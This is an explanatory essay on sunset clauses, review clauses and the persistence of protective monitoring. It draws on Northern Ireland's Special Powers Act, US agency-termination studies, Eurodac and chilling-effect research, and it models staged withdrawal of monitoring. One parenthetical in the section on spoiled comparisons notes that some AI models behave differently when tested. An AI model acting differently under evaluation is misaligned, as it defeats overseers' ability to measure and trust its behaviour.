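# Sunset Clauses and Periodic Review for Protective Monitoring and Enforcement

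## Protective monitoring, sunset clauses and reviews

Governments often respond to a danger by granting new powers to monitor people or enforce new rules on them. Police may gain the right to search houses without a warrant, or an inspectorate may gain access to a company's records. Something similar happens when a bank uses software to scan payments for fraud, or when a state begins to supervise companies that build AI systems. Because such powers are easier to grant than to withdraw, legislators sometimes write an ending into them. The best-known device is the sunset clause, which ends a power, law or body on a set date unless someone renews it.

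Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act originally had a sunset clause. It became law on 7 April 1922, amid widespread political violence, and section 12 kept it in force "for one year and no longer, unless Parliament otherwise determines". The Act, as transcribed in *Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act (Northern Ireland), 1922* (1922) on CAIN, an online archive on the Northern Ireland conflict, let the minister of home affairs impose curfews, ban meetings, enter any property and pass his powers on to any police officer. It also let courts have a man whipped for an arms offence. Maume, in *Special Powers Act*, writes that the Northern Irish parliament extended the Act that November to the end of 1923, renewed it each year until 1928, and then renewed it for five years. In 1933 parliament removed the expiry date. According to a minister's statement to the House of Lords in Hansard (1972),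 the official record of debates at Westminster, the 1933 Act kept the law in force *until* Parliament otherwise determined. The law would therefore continue if parliament did nothing, whereas under the 1922 wording it would have expired.

The UK Parliament ended the earlier law with the *Northern Ireland (Emergency Provisions) Act 1973* (1973), which passed on 25 July and took effect two weeks later. The earlier law had been written to last one year but had lasted fifty-one, and Maume notes that many of its provisions reappeared in the 1973 Act. Most of the 1973 Act was also due to expire after one year, but a minister could extend it by order for up to a year at a time, normally with the approval of both Houses.

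### What can outlast a harm

A protective function is a power, body or programme that monitors people or organisations, or enforces rules on them, to prevent a stated harm. Unless the harm is stated, nobody can tell whether the work is finished. The 1922 Act's stated purpose was "preserving the peace and maintaining order", and it is hard to think of an event that would have completed it.

Most protective functions have several parts, which can end at different times. Take an invented case. After a run of armed robberies, a city council passes a bylaw that lets a police unit photograph the number plate of every car entering the centre. Five things now exist that did not exist before:

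- the legal power, which is the bylaw;
- the body that uses it, here a unit of twelve officers with a budget;
- the individual order, such as a magistrate's permission to track one suspect's car for six months;
- the stored data, a growing file of plates, times and places;
- the technical system, meaning the cameras and the software that reads the plates.

If a council repealed a bylaw, the officers would still have their jobs, and the file and cameras would still be available for use under another bylaw. A legal power can also remain after its use stops. In Northern Ireland, the minister used internment (detention without trial) in 1922–1924, 1938–1946, 1956–1961 and 1971–1973, by Maume's dates. Between those periods, individual detentions ended and the camps emptied, but the power to intern people remained in law, so nobody had to ask parliament for it.

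### Four ways to write an ending

In the invented city, a sunset clause might read: "This bylaw expires on 31 December 2029 unless the council votes to extend it." If the council does nothing, the legal power lapses. A vote to continue a function past its expiry date is called a renewal. Some clauses allow any number of renewals, as the 1922 Act did, and others set a limit. Scotland's coronavirus law of 2020 ran for six months and could be extended twice, by six months each time, for a maximum of eighteen months, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). This kind of clause is part of a single law. Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* distinguishes it from a general sunset law, which requires a legislature to regularly review and reauthorise a whole set of agencies or programmes.

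A review clause requires someone to examine a function at set intervals, but the function continues unless someone acts on the findings. The city's version might require an auditor to report every two years on whether the cameras are still needed, but the cameras would keep running if councillors ignored the report. In 2011, British ministers announced a similar duty for new business regulation (Parallel Parliament, 2011). Within five years of a regulation taking effect, ministers were to publish a review of whether it had met its original objectives, was still needed and could be improved. Current UK guidance, *Business regulation*, sets out a softer duty. Ministers must include a review provision in new secondary legislation (rules they make under an existing Act) that regulates business, unless it would not be appropriate.

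An ending condition requires the function to stop once a stated fact is established or a stated level of performance is reached. The bylaw might require the cameras to be switched off once police have recorded fewer than five armed robberies a year for three years running, which could happen in 2028 or never. Unlike a date, this condition is tied to the harm itself, but it depends on an accurate measure, because it could also be met if police stopped recording robberies carefully.

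A transition clause keeps existing orders, investigations or data use lawful after the parent law expires, and sets how long they may continue. In the city, it might let the magistrate's six-month tracking order run its course and let prosecutors use stored plates in trials that have already begun, after which the police must delete the file. The 1973 Act treated directions and authorisations from the old Special Powers regime as though officials had issued them under the new Act, so far as the new Act allowed them. If the new Act's rules for criminal trials later expired, they would still govern trials already under way. A prosecution should not collapse halfway because a law expires, but a generous transition clause can keep much of a programme going after its law has gone.

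Legislators can combine sunset clauses with periodic reviews. Most of the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 was to expire after two years, though ministers could extend that term by six months or cut it short. Parliament also had to review the Act every six months until it expired.

### Ended, held down or changed

If robberies in the invented city fall from forty a year to three, the harm may have ended because the gang responsible is in prison and nobody has taken its place. The cameras may instead be deterring would-be robbers, who stay away because they expect the police to trace their cars. Or the harm may have changed form, and the same people now steal by telephone without driving into the centre.

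The right decision differs in each case, even though the crime figure is the same. If the gang is gone, the council should switch the cameras off. If the cameras are deterring robbers, switching them off would bring the robberies back, so the council should ask whether a less intrusive measure would work equally well. If the thieves have moved to telephone fraud, the cameras protect nobody, even if the danger is still real, and the city needs to replace them with a different function. The council needs evidence beyond the falling crime count to tell which case applies.

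Northern Ireland in the 1920s shows how hard this is. Violence declined from late 1922, which Maume attributes partly to enforcement of the Act and partly to the outbreak of civil war in the new Irish Free State. Moore (2022), in *Partition at 100*, gives the same two causes for the decline in activity by the Irish Republican Army (IRA), and neither historian estimates how much each contributed. In 1923, a minister could reasonably have thought that the Act was holding the violence down, and a critic that the fighting had simply moved south across the border.

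Defenders of the Act could cite the IRA's border campaign of 1956 to 1962 as evidence of an armed conspiracy that had never quite gone away. But a dormant threat is a weaker argument for a permanent law than it seems, because a parliament can pass a temporary law again. Moore points out that emergency powers in the south lapsed after the civil war. The southern state still set up military tribunals that could impose death sentences in the 1930s and 1940s, according to Maume, so losing the earlier powers had not left it defenceless.

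Donohue (1998), in *Regulating Northern Ireland*, finds that as violence declined, the northern government began to use the Act's regulations to stop people from expressing republican ideals, meaning support for a united Ireland. The justification also changed, from restoring order to protecting the constitution. By treating opposition to partition as sedition, ministers in effect claimed that this was the old harm in a new form. That claim is the easiest of the three to abuse, because an official can make it about almost any new target. It holds up reasonably well for the border campaign, in which the same organisation again took up arms, but not for a 1933 regulation that banned the display of the Irish tricolour. That ban was an example of function creep, in which a power spreads from the purpose that justified it to another one.

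### When protection becomes oppressive

A protective function becomes oppressive when it provides less protection but places the same burden on the people it watches. This can happen without any change in the law and without anyone intending it. *Dictatorship in Ulster*, a 1936 Spectator article on a critical report about the Act, made roughly this complaint. The magazine was willing to believe that the measures of 1922 had been no harsher than the circumstances warranted, but it objected that the government had kept the emergency system long after the emergency and had added to it.

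Many nationalists would have rejected even the first part. Michael Collins, who led the provisional government in the south, called the powers "offensive, not protective measures" in the year they became law, and Moore's figures help explain why. Nine of the eleven organisations the government outlawed were republican, as were most of the 140 publications it banned. Most of the 90 or so meetings and processions it prohibited between 1922 and 1950 were republican or opposed to partition. Few people were punished for loyalist violence against Catholics. The powers burdened mainly nationalists, and it was mainly unionists who felt protected by them. Only unionists debated the bill, because nationalist members were boycotting the new parliament.

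The people who bear the burden of monitoring or enforcement are often not the people it protects, so a legislature can just as easily make the opposite error and end a function that is still limiting a harm. Ending it relieves the people being watched and exposes the people it protected, who may have no more say in the decision than Belfast's nationalists had in 1922.

### Where the sunset idea came from

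Temporary laws are much older than the term "sunset clause". English parliaments were attaching expiry dates to statutes by 1500, and the Acts that suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a court examine one's detention) between 1689 and 1777 lasted five months on average, Prospect reports. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that every law should expire because the earth belongs to the living and no generation can bind the next. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months, which he rounded to nineteen years. He concluded that any law enforced for longer rested on force and not on right. He did not consider the power to repeal laws an equivalent safeguard, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. In *James Madison to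 Thomas Jefferson*, written the following February, Madison replied that the same obstacles would make good laws hard to renew, and that if a renewal failed, most property rights would lapse and people would fight over what remained. He preferred to treat a law that nobody repeals as one the living have tacitly accepted, though he allowed that expiry could be useful in particular cases.

Modern sunset laws began with a worry about bad drafting. Theodore Lowi, an American political scientist, proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. In *Lowi’s Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, a letter written some forty years later, he explained that he had never meant to shrink government. He wanted the approach of a statute's end to force a clearer rewriting, informed by ten years of use. Common Cause, a reform group, took up the idea and named it "sunset", but Lowi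 thought most of the substance was lost in the process. The group's Colorado chapter conceived the first state law, which Governor Richard Lamm signed on 22 April 1976. According to Licata's *Sunset laws*, an account from February 1977, the law scheduled 39 licensing and regulatory bodies, covering trades from barbers to hearing-aid dealers, to end over a six-year period. The legislature could extend a body for six years after public hearings at which the body had to show that the public needed it. A body that was not extended had one year to close its affairs. The law was aimed at agencies that drift into serving the industries they police, and security powers were not involved, although the premise, as Woodard and Howe (1989) put it in *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, was to end whatever was not necessary for public protection. Lamm wanted to see how the law worked before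 going further, but other states did not wait, and by 1982 36 of them had some version of it, according to McMurtry (2002) in *Federal Sunset Proposals*.

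## Why monitoring outlasts the harm and widens its target

Colorado's sunset law rested on a suspicion that public bodies continue after they are no longer needed. The lack of an expiry date helps them do so, but it doesn't explain why so few people try to repeal the laws behind them, or why a function's target so often grows while the original harm shrinks. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have proposed several causes, some based on experiments or complete counts and others on little more than good reasoning and a few striking cases.

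### Uneven blame

Suppose robberies have almost stopped in the invented city that photographs number plates. The official in charge thinks there is a 10% chance that they would return if he switched the cameras off. A return would do the city 100 units of harm. The cameras do 20 units of harm whatever happens, counting the money spent on them and the small loss of privacy for everyone who drives in.

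The official himself stands to lose different amounts. If he switches the cameras off and the robberies return, the newspapers will print his name, a harm he would rate at 100. If he keeps the cameras on, he has to answer a few letters of complaint, which he would rate at 1.

| | The harm is over | The harm would return without the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch the cameras off** | City loses 0, official loses 0 | City loses 100, official loses 100 |
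| **Keep the cameras on** | City loses 20, official loses 1 | City loses 20, official loses 1 |

The city loses 10 on average by switching the cameras off (a 10% chance of losing 100) and 20 by keeping them on, so it would do better without them. The official weighs the same 10 against a loss of only 1 to himself from keeping them on, so he leaves them on. Switching off benefits the city whenever the chance that the harm returns is below 20%, but it benefits the official only when that chance is below 1%. Between those figures, he keeps the cameras on against the city's interest, even if he is honest and has judged the risk correctly.

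The two cells in the bottom row are identical because, while the cameras run, nobody can see whether the robberies would have come back without them. This also explains why the arrangement lasts, since an official who keeps the cameras running out of caution never gets evidence that he could have turned them off.

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many participants would not give a child a hypothetical vaccine that could kill, even when it carried a lower risk of death than the disease. They judged a death they had caused by acting as worse than one they had allowed. Ending a programme is likewise an act, while letting it run hardly feels like a decision. Neither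 work studied officials who had closed a monitoring programme, so they support only indirectly the idea that officials are blamed more for ending one than for continuing it.

There is also good evidence that officials neglect protection. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared US disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although a dollar spent on preparation saved roughly fifteen dollars in later damage. Different numbers in the table can produce the same result. Suppose the programme comes out of the official's own budget, so keeping it costs him 10, and the harm would return slowly, mostly after he has left, so he would feel it as only 5. He would then end the programme even if he were certain the harm would return. On this reasoning,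 we would expect functions aimed at sudden, newsworthy harms such as bombings to last too long, and those aimed at slow or quiet harms to end too early.

### Organisations that take up new work

People who work for an organisation have skills, salaries and friendships tied up in it, which gives them their own reasons to keep it going. A body that earns fees from monitoring also has income to lose. In *The Volunteers* (1957), the American sociologist David Sills studied what happens when an organisation achieves its goal. The book is about the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio. The foundation paid for patients' care and for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, which proved effective in 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

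Sills thought the foundation would probably find another purpose, because it had a national network of practised fundraisers who had come to value the organisation for its own sake. He called this the succession of goals. In 1958, a year after his book appeared, the foundation began working on birth defects. It is now called the March of Dimes and still works on the health of mothers and babies.

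The charity moved on to birth defects as predicted, but that does not show that anything went wrong. Birth defects were a real harm, and donors who disagreed could stop giving, whereas taxpayers and the people an inspectorate watches cannot opt out. We also cannot tell from one charity how often organisations manage such a move.

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die by comparing the bodies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 bodies had gone, which Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put at 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed the agencies that the US government had created since 1946, excluding advisory and research bodies, and found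 that 251 of 426 had gone by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, although Lewis's article prints 62%.

Most of the gap comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. An agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1943 appears in neither of his two snapshots, so he did not count its closure. Kaufman admitted that his selection leaned heavily towards continuity. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organisations set up during Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936, and found that 54% lasted no more than twelve years. Kaufman's method would have missed all of these short-lived organisations. He also looked only at bodies inside the executive departments, which earlier research suggests are more sheltered than independent commissions.

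Researchers also differ on what counts as the death of an agency. Lewis excluded agencies that had only changed their name or moved whole into a larger one, but included those whose name, location and functions had all changed, even if their staff and some of their work carried on elsewhere. Boin and colleagues counted mergers and splits as deaths. *Organizational Demography* describes a broader definition, under which even a new name can mark the end of an organisation, and gives the example of the Dutch air traffic control service, which the government renamed in 1998. Counting more of these changes as deaths makes agencies appear shorter-lived.

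People under monitoring care about the monitoring itself, not which agency does it. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. The National Biological Service ended as a separate body around the same time, but most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost most of its functions along with its staff. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it. His recount refutes the claim that agencies are immortal, but neither he nor Kaufman measured how long their functions last.

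Lewis also modeled how different circumstances change an agency's risk of closing in a given year. The risk was 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. It more than tripled when control of both the White House and Congress passed from one party to the other. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive order. The model did not include whether the harm an agency fought had receded, so it does not measure how much that matters. But the results show that the timing of closures largely follows elections, which have no particular connection with the end of a danger.

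Boin and colleagues considered the simple alternative, that organisations die when their purpose becomes obsolete, but found too many exceptions. For example, the US government set up a helium reserve in the 1920s to supply its airships, and Congress did not act to close it until the mid-1990s. The New Deal organisations they studied do not fit Lewis's account neatly either, because 83% of those that died were abolished by Democrats, the party that had created them.

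An agency's age also seems to affect whether it is closed. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, assume that politicians take a risk when they create an agency, and that a drawback to closing one is that the closure is hard to undo. Politicians therefore wait to learn whether an agency is failing before they close it. Carpenter and Lewis estimate that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency starts. The New Deal organisations followed a similar pattern. Many closed early, few closed in middle age, and 16 of the 63 were still operating in 2007. An agency that survives its first couple of decades may be very hard to close.

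### Crises and the ratchet

Many protective functions begin in an emergency, as Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act did. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that emergencies permanently enlarge government. In a war or a depression, the public demands action and the government takes new powers. When the crisis passes, it gives up some of them, but not enough to return to its earlier path, so government is already larger when the next crisis begins. Higgs compared the process to a ratchet, which turns only one way.

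Higgs thought that government stays larger after a crisis largely because the crisis changes people's ideas. Officials learn new methods, courts approve powers they would once have struck down, and citizens get used to both. Laws passed in a crisis also stay on the books, where later leaders can use them. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies, and Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close every bank in the United States. The government also hides part of the cost of a crisis by conscripting soldiers and fixing prices instead of raising taxes enough to pay market rates. Higgs did not claim that crises always make government grow. The depression of the 1890s brought mass unemployment and violent strikes, but the federal government grew very little. He attributed this to leaders and judges who still believed in limited government.

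Karen Rasler and William Thompson had already tested part of this idea in *War Making and State Making* (1985). Using long runs of spending and tax figures for Britain, France, Japan and the United States, they found that the largest wars tended to raise both permanently, while smaller wars generally had little lasting effect. But US federal spending fell much further after the Second World War than the image of a ratchet suggests. It rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, and by 1948 it had fallen to 11–12%. Much of the later growth came with the Cold War and with pensions and health care. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest states in Europe, so government can grow without the crises in Higgs's account.

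Higgs responded to the spending figures by arguing that money is a poor measure of power, since a law that lets officials open letters costs almost nothing. This is a fair point, and it applies to surveillance more than to most things governments do. But it makes his theory harder to test, because there is no agreed unit for measuring the scope of authority, and a historian can nearly always find some power that survived.

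Counts of agencies are mixed evidence for the ratchet. Three-quarters of the New Deal organisations had gone by 2007, so crises do not only add to government. The eight set up to provide relief, which had the closest tie to the emergency, lasted about eight years on average. But the survivors include the Social Security Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, so a count of bodies understates what remained. Lewis found that the risk of closure was about two and a half times as high in wartime as in peacetime, since presidents reorganise agencies to fight a war. The ratchet is therefore best read as a tendency that depends on the crisis and the country. In Ireland, emergency powers lapsed in the south but stayed in the north.

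### Judgement when cases grow rare

All of this assumes that the people doing the monitoring can tell when the harm has receded, but *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that they may not be able to. In seven experiments at Harvard, with 342 students in the final analyses, the researchers showed participants a long series of items, asked them to pick out one type, and then made that type rarer.

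The simplest version used coloured dots. Each participant saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second, and pressed a key to say whether each was blue. For the first 200 dots, half came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed at 50% for one group, but for the other it fell in steps to 40%, 28%, 16% and finally 6%, where it remained from the 351st dot onwards. The first group judged the same colours the same way at the end as at the beginning. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, which hid part of the decline from them.

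Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the effect. They told 39 participants in advance how the number of blue dots would change, and those who faced a decline still changed their judgements. In an experiment with 91 people, they asked some participants to judge a dot the same way each time they saw it. They gave others the same instruction and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted. The fitted model suggests that the bonus weakened the shift by roughly 30%, and that the instruction alone did not weaken it. An abrupt drop from 50% to 6% had about the same effect as a gradual one. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, participants' idea of blue narrowed. If this carries over to real harms, people who see many more serious cases will start to overlook borderline ones.

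Judging a dot is much simpler than judging a police file, so two of the experiments used harder material. In one, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces, ranging from unthreatening to threatening, belonged to someone who was a threat. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In the other, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which other people had rated beforehand. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

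Gilbert told Medical Xpress (2018) that people whose job is to reduce something cannot always tell when their work is done. He added that awareness of the problem was not enough to prevent it, and that no one yet knew what would be. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) offered a partial answer. They compared the finding with older studies in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. When targets are rare, searchers usually become more reluctant to report one and miss more of them. In some experiments the share of missed targets rose from 10% to 30% or 40%. Lyu and colleagues found that which error people made depended on feedback. Without it, participants widened the category, as the students in Levari's study had. When the experimenters told them after each answer whether they were right, they became too strict instead.

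Later work supports the role of feedback but makes the original effect look less general. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such studies. When people judged images of skin lesions without feedback, the category stretched only a little. In a road hazard test, people without feedback were more willing to report a hazard than those with it, but not enough to count as an expanding category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on telling cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Both groups became stricter when cancerous cells were rare and they received feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. So the expansion appears most clearly when people place single items on a sliding scale, and it weakens in tasks closer to trained professional work.

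Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, raise another doubt, about whether the effect comes from a basic feature of perception. In experiments on body size, it appeared when people judged women's bodies but not men's. They also trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare, and it made the opposite error, favouring the category that had become common. That result is better evidence of what a simple learning model lacks than of how people judge. Levari's 2022 follow-up, which they also describe, is more useful. The effect shrank or vanished when he widened the range of the rare category as it became rarer, as though participants were judging each item by its place among those they had recently seen. The original study is now a candidate for fresh replication, and FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page on a site for researchers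 who want to repeat published work, invites collaborators.

Feedback after each decision therefore matters a great deal. A radiologist may eventually find out which patients had cancer, but an analyst who puts a harmless man on a watch list will probably never learn that he was harmless. In the laboratory, categories widened when participants lacked such feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made participants too ready to report cancer. Security agencies arguably get similarly skewed feedback, since a missed attack leads to an inquiry while a needless investigation usually has no consequences for the agency. If so, the uneven blame that keeps a programme open may also lead it to watch people on weaker grounds.

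Unlike a student at a screen, an organisation can guard against this drift by writing down its definition, keeping old cases for comparison, and having a second person judge files without knowing when they arrived. Levari and colleagues did not test any of these defences. Their experiments lasted a single session and involved no co-workers, supervisors or courts. They show that an honest person's standard can drift without his noticing, but not how much of any agency's growth this explains.

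### New uses for stored data

A monitoring function can also widen because somebody else finds a use for its records, even when people judge cases the same way as before. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defined function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Under this definition, an added use counts only if it changes what the system is for and comes about in a way that denies people a proper chance to object. Applying the label partly requires judgement, so fair-minded people can disagree about whether function creep has occurred in the same database.

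Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, is one of the best-documented cases. The EU adopted the founding regulation in December 2000, and the system began operating in January 2003. Member states took the fingerprints of everyone aged 14 or over who claimed asylum, and of people they caught crossing an external border irregularly. The purpose was administrative. EU rules make one state responsible for each asylum claim, and a match showed that another state had already registered the person. The central system kept asylum seekers' prints for up to ten years.

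By the time anyone proposed police access, the database already held prints from many people whom nobody suspected of a crime. In 2013 the EU passed a regulation that let police forces and Europol, its police agency, search the prints in cases of terrorism and other serious crime, starting in July 2015. The limits included requiring police to try their own fingerprint databases first and to have reasonable grounds to think that the search would help in a specific case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected in 2012 that governments should not use data for a new purpose just because they already hold it, and that nobody had shown that police needed this access.

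In 2024 the EU replaced the regulation again, and the new rules apply from June 2026. They lower the minimum age from 14 to six, add facial images, and keep the data of people who cross a border irregularly for five years, up from eighteen months under the 2013 regulation. They also give the database a much broader role in controlling irregular migration and returning people to their countries of origin.

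Each step went through the EU's ordinary legislative process, with published drafts and votes, so Koops's word "imperceptibly" describes the whole sequence better than any single step. Each step also had a sensible argument behind it. A detective with an unidentified print from a murder scene can point to a particular victim, while the burden of one more search falls on asylum seekers in general, who cannot vote. Once the prints exist, another search costs very little, and collecting and storing such data has also become cheaper. A minister who refuses access risks being blamed for keeping a murderer's name from the police, an example of the uneven blame shown in the earlier table.

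Eurodac shows clearly how a database's purpose can widen, but not how often this happens. Scholars write about databases whose purpose widened and hardly ever about ones that did their original job and closed. Lewis found the same weakness in Kaufman's sample of agencies and corrected it, but no one has done this for databases.

### The burden on the people watched

In the payoff table, the cameras lower the city's payoff by 20 and the official's by only 1. The city's loss is hard to measure because much of it consists of things that people stop doing. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activity because they fear being watched or punished for it.

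Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, tried to measure a chilling effect in *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney chose 48 English-language Wikipedia articles whose subjects matched terrorism-related terms the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He collected their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014. His method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line before an event and another after it, then tests whether the level drops suddenly at the event and whether the slope changes.

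Views of the Wikipedia articles on terrorism had been rising before June 2013. They then dropped by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and kept declining over the following months. Articles on other subjects that Penney used for comparison did not show a similar fall, so a general decline in Wikipedia use is an unlikely explanation. Reading about terrorism is legal, and it is hard to follow the news without doing some of it.

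The design still does not rule out other explanations. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, and probably sent people to articles about terrorism. Some of the later fall may be that interest fading. The page-view data also excluded mobile phones, which accounted for a growing share of traffic. An interrupted time series with a single break cannot separate the effect of the Snowden stories from the effect of anything else that changed in the same month. With only forty-eight articles, news about one or two subjects could move the total, which is why Penney dropped the article on Hamas from part of his analysis. Page views also don't show who stopped reading or why.

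A second study makes coincidence less likely. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data from several countries and asked people to rate search terms by how likely they were to get someone into trouble. Searches for terms people thought could cause trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent after June 2013. This drop is much smaller than the one Penney found, but it may be a better estimate of the effect because the study covered many more terms. However, both studies measured the response to news about surveillance, not the effect of a programme people had known about for years.

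Monitoring can also deter people from using services they need. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne used two large surveys of young people. Those who had been stopped by police, arrested or jailed were less likely than similar people to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or volunteer groups, which mostly don't keep records. People who were simply withdrawn or disorganised should have avoided both, so the contrast supports her view that they were avoiding records. Because she could not assign police contact at random, some unmeasured difference between the groups may still explain part of it. If she is right, some people go without medical care because of monitoring that had nothing to do with medicine. Neither the hospitals they avoid nor the official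 who decides whether to continue the monitoring receives complaints from them.

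## Telling a harm that has passed from one that is being held down

The benefits of monitoring can be as hard to see as its burdens. A robbery count may be low because a gang has left or because cameras are deterring it. To tell which, an official needs evidence that would differ between the two cases.

### When a function is worth keeping

A protective function is worth keeping if the harm it prevents is greater than its running cost plus the burden on the people it watches:

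(incidents without it − incidents with it) × harm per incident > running cost + burden

The city's cameras in the earlier table failed this test because they cost twice as much as the harm they could be expected to prevent.

The running cost is in the budget. Police records show how many incidents occur while the function runs, provided officers don't broaden their definition of an incident as cases become rarer. The harm per incident takes more judgement to estimate, because a robbery can mean a lost phone or a death, and some of the harm is hidden, as the research on people who avoid hospitals suggests. But the decision usually depends mainly on how many incidents there would be without the function, which nobody can observe while it covers everyone.

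The condition adds up gains and losses regardless of who has them, so a programme that protects a majority by harassing a minority could meet it. Whether a programme meets the condition also depends on the alternatives. If better street lighting would prevent nine-tenths of the same robberies, only the remaining tenth counts as a benefit of the cameras. A council can also apply the condition to part of a function, because daily inspections may not meet it even if monthly ones would.

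### Withdrawing monitoring from a tenth of the sites

Suppose a government put 500 warehouses under constant video monitoring after a wave of arson, and they now have a total of two arson fires a year. Without the monitoring, there might be 40 fires a year, in which case it prevents 95% of them, or there might still be only two, in which case it prevents none. Either way, there would be two fires a year for as long as the monitoring continues, so another decade of records would not help to determine which is true.

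The government could find out through staged withdrawal, which means removing monitoring from some sites first and comparing them with the rest. It might switch off monitoring at 50 randomly chosen warehouses and leave it on at the other 450. If monitoring has been preventing 40 fires a year across all 500, those 50 should have about four in the next year. If there would be only two fires a year without monitoring, the 50 should have an average of 0.2. When fires are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing any given number of them. The chance of seeing none is e^−m, where m is the expected number and e is about 2.718.

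| Fires at the 50 warehouses in one year | If the true rate is 40 and monitoring prevents 95% | If the true rate is 2 and monitoring prevents none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 82% |
| One | 7% | 16% |
| Two or more | 91% | 2% |

A year without a fire is therefore about 45 times as likely if the monitoring does nothing as it is if the monitoring was holding the fires down. A minister who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now be about 98% sure that the monitoring does nothing, and even one who had been 90% sure that it was holding the fires down should now be about 83% sure that it does nothing.

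A single fire during the test would be weak evidence for switching off the rest of the monitoring, because it is about twice as likely if the monitoring does nothing as if it works. But newspapers would probably report it as proof that the government had been reckless, so it would help if the minister published the expected numbers before the test began.

The test can also do harm. If the monitoring works, switching it off at 50 warehouses will cause nearly four extra fires. A government might accept extra fires in empty buildings but not extra kidnappings. With kidnappings, it would do better to reduce the monitoring than to remove it, and to be ready to restore it quickly.

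### What can spoil the comparison

The figures in the table are calculated as if every warehouse faced the same danger and one fire did not make another more likely. An official who picks the 50 safest warehouses will see few fires that year whether or not the danger has passed, which is why the choice should be random. Even a random sample can mislead if the danger is concentrated in a few warehouses. If arsonists only ever target ten of the 500, a random sample of 50 will miss all ten about a third of the time.

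Fires may also come in clusters. If a gang sets four fires in one weekend and then stops for a year, four expected fires mean only one expected weekend of fires. The chance of a quiet year at the 50 warehouses then rises from 2% to 37%, even though the monitoring is preventing 38 fires a year across the country.

People can react to the test itself. Arsonists who learn which warehouses have no monitoring may move there from the others, which would make the monitoring seem to have prevented more fires than it did. If they don't know which warehouses have changed, they may stay away from all of them, and the monitoring will look useless even though its reputation still deters them. (AI testers face a related problem, because some models behave differently when tested.) Arsonists may also take longer than a year to notice the change.

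Some harms are discovered mainly through the monitoring itself. A fire brigade will count warehouse fires with or without cameras, but if a tax office stops auditing a group of firms, recorded evasion in that group will fall to almost nothing. A staged withdrawal therefore needs a measure of harm that does not come from the monitoring.

### What a quiet record can rule out

The example allowed only two explanations, but the true rate could be anywhere between two and 40. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for this kind of question. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. To derive this limit, we find the chance *p* at which *n* trials without an event would have a probability of only 5%. That probability is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting it equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*,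 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is good when *n* is above 30.

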